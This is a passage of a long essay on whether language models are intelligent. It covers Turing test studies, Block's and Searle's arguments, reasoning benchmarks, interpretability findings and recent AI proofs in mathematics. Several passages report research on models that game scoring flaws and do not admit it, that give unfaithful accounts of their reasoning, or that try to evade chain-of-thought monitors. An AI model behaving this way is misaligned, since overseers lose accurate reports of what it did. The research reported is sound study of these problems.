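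A later experiment in Finland supports that reading. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and the spoken language differs markedly from the written one. They had the model write its own instructions from the description given to the human players, which reduced the researchers' contribution to its performance. Judges could ask whatever they liked, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

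With so few games, the result is also compatible with judges whose true accuracy is about two in three. The judges' reasons are more informative. Those who relied on language often took slang and loose grammar as signs of a person, and they were wrong more often than right. Those who probed for known limitations of language models did better. Segersven and Henttonen regard the game as a test of whether someone can pass as a member of a community. In earlier research, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, which is not a measure of their intelligence.

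The format matters too. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken conversations were right about 73% of the time, which suggests that voice is harder to imitate than text. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the judge was a model, Claude Opus 4.6, which read pairs of transcripts and picked out the conversation between two people 78% of the time. Rapaport therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a system has passed "the" Turing test. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation with an ordinary person and aggressive probing by an expert. The interrogators in California and online were mostly having friendly conversations.

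### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that a system might pass the Turing test with any judge, however expert, and still have no intelligence at all.

1. There are only finitely many conversations of a given length.
2. In principle, people could write down all those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible.
3. A machine could store the list. Each time the judge typed something, it would find a listed conversation that began with everything said so far and give the next reply.
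4. This machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge said, so it would pass.
5. The machine only looks things up, so it is not intelligent. Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.
6. Therefore the ability to behave intelligently is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its behaviour.

The argument depends most on step 5, which relies on intuition. That intuition probably comes from cases like the student who has memorised leaked exam answers. An examiner can expose that student with an unexpected question, but Block's machine has an answer to every question that fits within the time limit. A committed behaviourist can reply that nobody has ever met anything like this machine and that intuitions about it are worth little. Most people will still side with Block, I suspect because they can see exactly how the machine works and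 that all it does is search.

Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, and it certainly isn't possible in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^100, or 10^400, conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A fairer count is much lower, because most of those conversations are gibberish and the machine needs just one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge contributes 50 of the words and only ten words would be natural at each point, 10^50 conversations remain, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A language model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 2 × 10^12 bytes, far too few to store that many conversations.

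So no language model is Block's machine. When a model responds sensibly to remarks that nobody has made before, it must be using something more general than a list of whole conversations. That doesn't show that it is reasoning. ELIZA is tiny compared with such a list, and it works by matching a few patterns and turning the user's statements into questions. A language model might combine a vast number of such shortcuts with memorised passages, and Nguyen notes that models do reproduce some of their training text. Finding out whether a model does this or reasons takes evidence from inside it, which belongs in the discussion of reasoning.

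The arithmetic also doesn't refute Block's conclusion, because he was arguing about what intelligence is, not about which machines anyone could build. But it does make behaviour stronger evidence, because no machine that anyone could build would be able to give sensible replies over a long and unpredictable conversation by simple lookup. The games that Jones and Bergen analysed were a much weaker test, with a median of eight messages and a lot of small talk.

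### The Chinese Room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle argued that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside send in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows the rules to match the shapes with other shapes and sends those out. Chinese readers find the answers excellent, but Searle understands none of the Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either.

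The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rulebook and his notes. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics say that this begs the question, since the memorised program might understand things that Searle does not. They are right that a part can lack what the whole has, but that doesn't show that this system understands Chinese, so the exchange does little to settle the question.

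Others proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the camera signals would reach him as more symbols. Another proposal was to have the program simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought this would copy the pattern of activity without the brain's power to produce understanding, much as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But he never identified that power, and individual nerve cells don't understand Chinese any more than he does.

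Another reply, close in spirit to Turing, is that we credit other people with understanding based only on their behaviour. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. Segersven and Henttonen raise a different doubt, that both Searle and Block underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes.

Searle's argument is about understanding, which is easy to confuse with intelligence and consciousness. The room could be highly intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only success. Understanding is a grasp of what words and situations mean, while consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. People in dreamless sleep still know their own language while experiencing nothing, and a newborn can feel pain without understanding a word. A language model that proves a theorem has shown ability, but claiming that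 it understands the theorem or enjoyed the proof requires a further argument.

### Hinton's argument from prediction

Hinton has made all three claims about language models. Nguyen classifies his verdict as one about behaviour, but Hinton's own words suggest something else. In the 2023 CBS interview, he accepted that these systems only predict the next word but denied that this counted against them. He said, "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately."

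Hinton illustrated the point with a riddle for GPT-4. Some rooms in a house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones to fade. Hinton thinks a system can't reliably predict the words of a correct answer unless something inside it keeps track of the rooms, the paint and the time.

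This is an inference from behaviour to its cause. Someone who judged by behaviour alone would not need it, because good answers would be enough. Hinton thinks the answers are good *because* the model understands, and he could be wrong about that even if every answer were perfect. Nguyen's label fits Hinton's evidence better than it fits his claim.

Block's machine shows that accurate prediction doesn't logically require understanding, since a complete list would predict perfectly. Hinton can reply that no such list would fit in a real model, and the arithmetic supports him. But he still has to show that having a general procedure amounts to understanding, and a single riddle isn't enough to show that, particularly if similar riddles appeared in the training text. His argument is strongest when a model predicts well in situations unlike any in its training data.

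Prediction also has no obvious bearing on experience. In the same interview, Hinton said that the systems had experiences but probably weren't conscious, meaning that they had little self-awareness. By January 2025 he had gone further and told the British radio station LBC that he thought AI might already be conscious. He argued that a person would remain conscious if artificial parts that did the same job replaced their brain cells one by one. That argument also depends on what happens inside, and even if it succeeds, it applies to a copy of a brain, which a language model is not.

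### When fluent talk misleads

Block and Searle warned against concluding too much from perfect behaviour, but in everyday use people may conclude too much even from behaviour that is merely fluent. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) uses "seeming intelligence" for the impression of intelligence that a user forms by interacting with a system. It traces this impression to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit even a simple chatbot with knowledge and reasoning. Inferring knowledge from fluency is reasonable enough with people, because someone who explains a subject clearly has usually learned it. Language models are trained to produce plausible text, so their fluency is a much poorer guide to whether they are right.

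Turing test results show that a system can seem human without seeming intelligent. ELIZA passed for human in 23% of games, and many interrogators chose it because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass worked partly by making it appear to know less than it did.

Rapaport argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. A person who accepts the AI summary at the top of a page of search results treats it as equal to a knowledgeable human's answer, without asking whether the system thinks. He has a point about the social effects of AI, since bad medical advice does the same harm whatever its source. But a user deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know more than whether it seems intelligent.

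A system's account of its own conduct can be especially misleading. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempt and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore uses a second model to read the full record of each run, including every action, and has people check the transcripts behind its published results.

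## Reasoning: how an answer is reached

Suppose a teacher asks three pupils to simplify the fraction 16/64. One remembers the answer, 1/4, from homework. Another crosses out the 6 in both numbers, which also leaves 1/4. The third divides both numbers by 16. All three are right, but only the third reasoned, because only her steps support the answer. Crossing out digits is a shortcut, a rule with no sound basis that happens to give correct answers in some cases.

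The teacher could tell the pupils apart by setting another fraction, but would have to choose it carefully. With 26/65, the first pupil has no answer to remember, but crossing out the 6s still gives the correct answer, 2/5. The trick fails on 36/64, where it gives 3/4 instead of 9/16. A wrong answer can also mislead the teacher, because the third pupil could reason her way to one by slipping in a division.

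Block's machine, which looks up every reply, is an extreme version of the first pupil. Real language models are harder to classify because they might recall, use shortcuts and reason in different parts of the same answer, and because outsiders rarely know which problems were in the training text.

### LeCun on prediction and planning

LeCun ranked AI below cats and dogs in February 2024, complaining partly that the systems could not plan or reason well, as Nguyen notes. He elaborated on a podcast in December 2025, saying that intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

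A person getting a sofa through a narrow door might imagine tilting it, realise that a leg would catch, and imagine turning it first, all before lifting it. LeCun wants machines to plan in a similar way, using a model of how the world changes to predict the results of possible actions and then choosing the action that would come closest to the goal. He doubts that predicting text will ever produce such a model, because the real world is far more complicated than language.

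In a 2023 talk, LeCun had also given a mathematical reason for doubting long generated answers. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun thought that only a major redesign would fix this. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that later text cannot correct them, and reasoning models often go back and correct their work.

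By October 2026 he was making a narrower argument. In Seoul, he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he described as tasks with predictable sequences, but said they don't understand the physical world, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

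Different evidence would count against each claim. A long, correct argument on a new problem, with early steps that become useful only much later, would count against the 2024 claim. The claim LeCun made in Seoul needs a physical test, such as whether a language model can control a robot in an unfamiliar house and do a new chore without practice. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model, because a system that passed would probably have trained on video and robot data, and LeCun could then call it a world model. Driving is a less useful test of reasoning because the comparison with a teenager is mainly about how much practice a learner needs, and the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move.

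### Competence and performance

An ability does not always show in behavior. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, which here means the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion rather than a score. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Image-recognition programs sometimes confidently label patterns that look like nonsense to people. These labels may not show that the programs process images differently from people, because the programs have to choose from a fixed list, while people can call a pattern meaningless. In experiments Firestone describes, people who also had to choose from the programs' labels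 tended to pick the same ones. He recommends putting people and machines under similar constraints before concluding that either lacks an ability.

Correct answers can also mislead. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because he was reacting to small movements the questioner made without noticing. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell treats the horse as a warning for AI research. She argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and could adapt the ones psychologists use with babies and animals.

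In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways human standards can distort how we judge a machine. The first is to overlook an obstacle that hides an ability. For example, a model that answers wrongly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical may still assign the grammatical one a higher probability, so the obstacle is the form of the question. The second, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a method as not real competence merely because people do not use it.

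Both warnings are sound, but a system's defender could use the first to excuse any failure. The excuse is convincing only if someone can identify the obstacle, remove it, and show that the system then succeeds.

### Altered problems and puzzles

Researchers alter familiar problems for the same reason the teacher sets a second fraction. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple turned 100 school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o, one of the best at the time, lost less than a percentage point.

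In a harder test, the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each problem. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by about 17 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training rather than reasoning formally.

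Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that chance could explain many of the drops in the first test, and that the new numbers were often larger and so harder to calculate with. The kiwi result is harder to explain away. It shows models using a shortcut, roughly "do something with every number in the question", but not that they always did so, since o1-preview still got most of these problems right.

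*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles that can be made steadily larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The researchers gave the models 25 attempts at each puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

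The ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models were ahead on medium ones. Beyond a certain size both failed completely, and the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had tokens to spare. Supplying the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Length alone does not easily explain this difference, and the researchers suspected that the model had seen few such crossings in training.

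Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed Claude Opus as a co-author and, he later explained, began as a joke, but its main points were serious. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the original researchers had scored models as failing them. The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more output than the limit allowed. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, instead of the moves themselves, they could handle 15 discs.

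The point about output is correct for large towers but not for smaller ones. The numbers below assume that a move takes roughly ten tokens to write down.

| Discs | Fewest moves | Approximate tokens | Fits within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

The models were already failing at eight to ten discs, far below the limit. Asking for a program removes the problem of length, but the result is also hard to interpret, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

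In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested models with the disputed obstacles removed. When given only solvable river crossings, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when allowed to work in stages. The test format therefore explains the most dramatic river-crossing failures, but not all of the difficulty with the tower.

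Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described how Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their software prompted the model for one move at a time, sampled several answers and accepted a move only when it was well ahead in the vote. They also supplied the method in the instructions, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could have found it. It does show that long procedures need not fail in the way LeCun's formula predicts, provided something catches the errors along the way.

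The best models of 2026 are far more consistent than those tested in the Apple papers, though not perfectly so. Kelly and colleagues found lapses on easy prompts, but these mostly involved reading images, so they are weak evidence of a failure to reason.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine the calculation that produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in network whose parts, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They traced which features activated which others, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

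One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the intermediate step of identifying the state. There was also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model used memorised association alongside inference.

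Its method of adding 36 and 59 was stranger. One group of features estimated the total at around 92, and another calculated from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the total must end in 5. Together they gave 95. Few people add this way, but unlike crossing out the 6s, the method works for a good reason. Only one number ending in 5 lies within five of the estimate, so the answer is right whenever the estimate is off by less than five. Rejecting the method because it is unfamiliar would be the chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

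The same research found planning on a small scale. The model was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and the line it wrote led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". A model that generates one token at a time can evidently choose the last word of a line in advance and select earlier words that lead to it. This contradicts the claim that language models never plan, although planning the end of a line is much easier than planning in a changing physical world.

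These findings cover a few prompts and one fairly small model from 2024. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the stand-in network does not capture everything the original does. Interventions like the one with California are still the best evidence on this question, because they test whether a step caused the answer, which neither a score nor a transcript can establish.

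### Does the written working reflect the real process?

After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The model had learned to explain addition the way textbooks do, but it had learned to add by a different method, which its features carried out.

Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's stated reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. They gave models several worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), followed by a new question. The models often chose (A) when it was wrong and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

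Reasoning models were more open about such influences, but not reliably. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, compared models' answers to questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring could be exploited. The models learned to exploit it almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

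Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it attempted a calculation that it could not do unaided. The prompt included an answer that the user had supposedly worked out. The model reasoned backwards from that answer to pick an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented the result as if it had calculated it.

A model's account of its reasoning may leave out a hint and still contain steps that affect the answer. One way to check is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The final answer usually changed on some tasks, but on others it usually stayed the same, so the written reasoning had made little difference there.

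A model's written working seems to be a better guide to how it solved a hard problem than to how it answered an easy one. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model can solve an easy problem internally, whatever it writes, but needs the text to keep track of intermediate results on a hard one. In their experiments, models that needed written steps struggled to hide what they were doing without a good deal of help. Even on hard problems, the written working is a poor guide to the full range of influences on the answer.

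### From found answers to new proofs

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. The answers were correct, but observers had mistakenly believed that the model worked them out itself.

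Eleven mathematicians designed First Proof to prevent that mistake. The test consisted of ten research problems whose solutions had never been published, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). The problems required complete arguments in specialised fields, and OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that only experts could judge most attempts. After hearing from some experts, the company believed that at least five of its ten attempts were correct. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded from the results that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

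That was in February, and in May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about points in the plane. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems from sphere packing to group theory. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. One depended on an argument from a 2016 paper on packing balls in many dimensions, and the other combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* concluded that the model's strength was patiently assembling pieces, not making a profound leap.

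The complaint about credit is serious, but it does not show that the model failed to reason. The pupil who divided by 16 was also using a method that someone had taught her. To combine two known ideas into a proof that neither contains, someone has to see that they fit together and show that they do. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

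OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October with hundreds of other results, is a stronger case. The conjecture concerns optimisation problems that computers cannot solve exactly in a reasonable time. It implies that for many of them no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods, unless all such problems turn out to be easy. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, which records a choice redundantly so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few bits.

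The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her first reactions to the model's proof appear in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by Scott Aaronson, her husband and a fellow computer scientist. She found that the proof uses a completely new code, unlike either of the usual ones, and described it as "some crazy recursive construction". She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. Human researchers had been making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three who rushed out a milestone result of their own. But if Moshkovitz is right about the code, the model did more than assemble published pieces.

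Another of OpenAI's results went against expert opinion. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes a number of steps that grows roughly as n to some power, and many specialists were confident that the lowest possible power was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). He had expected proving anything above 2 to be about as hard as the most famous problem in his field. A system that could only repeat the literature would have been more likely to answer 2.

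### What a correct proof shows about process

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

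*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the check. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs, that it proves that statement and no other, and that several separately written checkers accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files himself and found no errors.

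Checking a proof in Lean shows whether the steps support the conclusion, but not how anyone found them. A system could in principle make vast numbers of guesses and keep those that Lean accepted, but Lean also accepts endless valid steps that bring the proof no closer. A proof that required 100 choices, each among ten valid moves, would have 10^100 possible routes. The system therefore needs a way to select promising steps, and if nobody had proved the theorem, it could not recall the whole route from memory. Selecting those steps is a large part of what people call reasoning in a mathematician.

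Alpöge did some of that selecting in the Riemann case. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. The objection is fair for this proof, and Alpöge and Claude share the credit. It applies much less to the October results. Most of those came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) puts the average computation at about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro.

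Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, describing both as brute force in a special field. Mathematics has Lean to catch errors and a library of over two million lines of checked results to build on, while medicine and business have nothing similar. That is a good reason not to expect equal success elsewhere, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, accepts that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But this argument concerns the range of a model's abilities, and a model limited to mathematics could still reason about it, as a mathematician who cannot plan a wedding does.

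De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that proofs have traditionally been something people can understand and share. By that standard, 17 million lines of code are not yet a satisfactory proof. Within two days Rubinstein had a 265-page draft of an explanation, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the theorem to one main inequality, and that inequality to 13 statements still to be explained. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem was prized partly because it seemed to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports one number theorist's observation that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

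Some sceptical claims have nonetheless become untenable. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only string together fragments of their training text. Aaronson used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and taken literally it cannot account for a correct proof that was not in the text. Another is LeCun's claim of 2024 that AI cannot plan or reason well, which is now false of mathematics. His formula for accumulating errors also fails here. By that formula, even with a one-in-a-million chance of error per line, 17 million lines would be flawless only about once in 24 million attempts. The system succeeded because it could detect and correct errors. LeCun might reply that a model working with a proof checker is the kind of redesign he had in mind, but he would then be conceding that a language model can supply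 the ideas.

The proofs do not test his claim about the physical world, because proving a theorem does not require a system to foresee that a stack of plates will fall. They also do not show how closely the models' accounts of their reasoning match what happened inside them. OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning with the October results. To learn whether the steps in those summaries produced the proofs, researchers would have to alter some of those steps and see whether the argument changed, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

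## Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, while Deep Blue's programmers wrote much of what grandmasters know about chess positions into its code. Chollet proposed to measure instead how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and how much practice it had.

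### Chollet's formula

His measure is an average over a chosen set of tasks:

I = average over tasks T of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach at task T, and w is the value the tester places on reaching it.
- C is a course of practice that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The sum runs over all such courses.
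- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before it began to practise.
- E is experience, the relevant information that practice supplied and the system did not already have.
- G is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the priors nor a perfect grasp of the practice material would supply.

Chollet measures the last three using Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did for environments, and expresses each as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of the three. A learner driver who has practised only on dry roads in daylight faces little of it on another dry road but a lot on ice at night.

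Three hypothetical systems learn to play a new card game equally well. The first two start with 20% of the winning strategy, and each practice game contains 8% of it. The quick learner takes in everything and needs 10 games. The slow learner takes in very little, so the same lessons are still new to it in the next game, and it needs 1,000 games. The third system also needs only 10 games, but its designers had built in 95% of the strategy.

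| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Pre-loaded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice games | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Generalisation difficulty (G) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 at most |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 80 | 0.05 |
| G / (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.05 at most |

The quick learner scores about 80 times as high for learning efficiency as the slow one, although the two play equally well. The pre-loaded system needed no more games than the quick learner, but it scores at most a tenth as high because its designers left it little to learn.

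Nobody can compute this formula or Legg and Hutter's exactly, so the numbers in the table are made up. A tester also has to choose the tasks and their values. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it. That seems right, since people show intelligence both when they learn card games quickly and when they play a difficult hand well after decades of practice.

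### Learning and doing

A system that could do everything from the start would have no intelligence under Chollet's formula, because it would have nothing left to generalise to. The same system would score very high under Legg and Hutter's formula. The two formulas differ on whether intelligence is the ability to do things or the ability to learn them.

In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler objected that standard definitions of superintelligence "conflate learning with competence". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing a job well. Drexler had already distinguished general learning from universal competence in a 2018 talk, *Reframing superintelligence*. Developers routinely separate the two when they train a system, stop the training and then sell the result. A tax program that applies this year's rules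 perfectly is competent, but it stops being competent when the rules change.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026) sort definitions of AGI along two axes in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The first is whether a system must already be able to *do* tasks or be able to *learn* them. They want the field to choose learning. The second is scope, which can be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important tasks people can do. Several definitions fit as follows:

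| Definition | Do or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Do | Anything a computer can simulate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Do | What an educated adult can do |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Do | Most economically valuable work |
| Chollet's AGI | Learn | What people can learn |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Learn | Anything useful, including things people cannot do |

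The last row is their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue against "general" intelligence on the grounds that even people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but he is good only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They therefore reject Chollet's practice of measuring progress against people, though they say his definition is the closest to theirs.

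They also argue that no system could be good at everything, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem supports their argument less than they suggest, because it gives every problem equal weight, including the countless problems with no pattern to find. Legg and Hutter give simpler problems more weight, so a method that looks for patterns does have an advantage.

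Speed of learning is also harder to measure than the proposal implies. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise definitions based on what a system can do because a tester would need an ever-growing list of tasks. But measuring learning speed also requires a list of tasks, since one system may learn languages quickly and card games slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify what makes a task useful enough to include.

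### Puzzles that nobody could practise for

Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second, such as by filling in every enclosed shape, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to hold the terms of the formula steady. They rely only on what he took to be common human priors, such as the ideas of an object and of symmetry. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, which limits experience, and has its own rule, so what worked on the last one may not help.

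The test remained difficult for AI systems for five years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handmade operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, mainly by continuing to train its network during the test on each puzzle's examples. Language models that answered without working through intermediate steps did badly throughout, regardless of their size.

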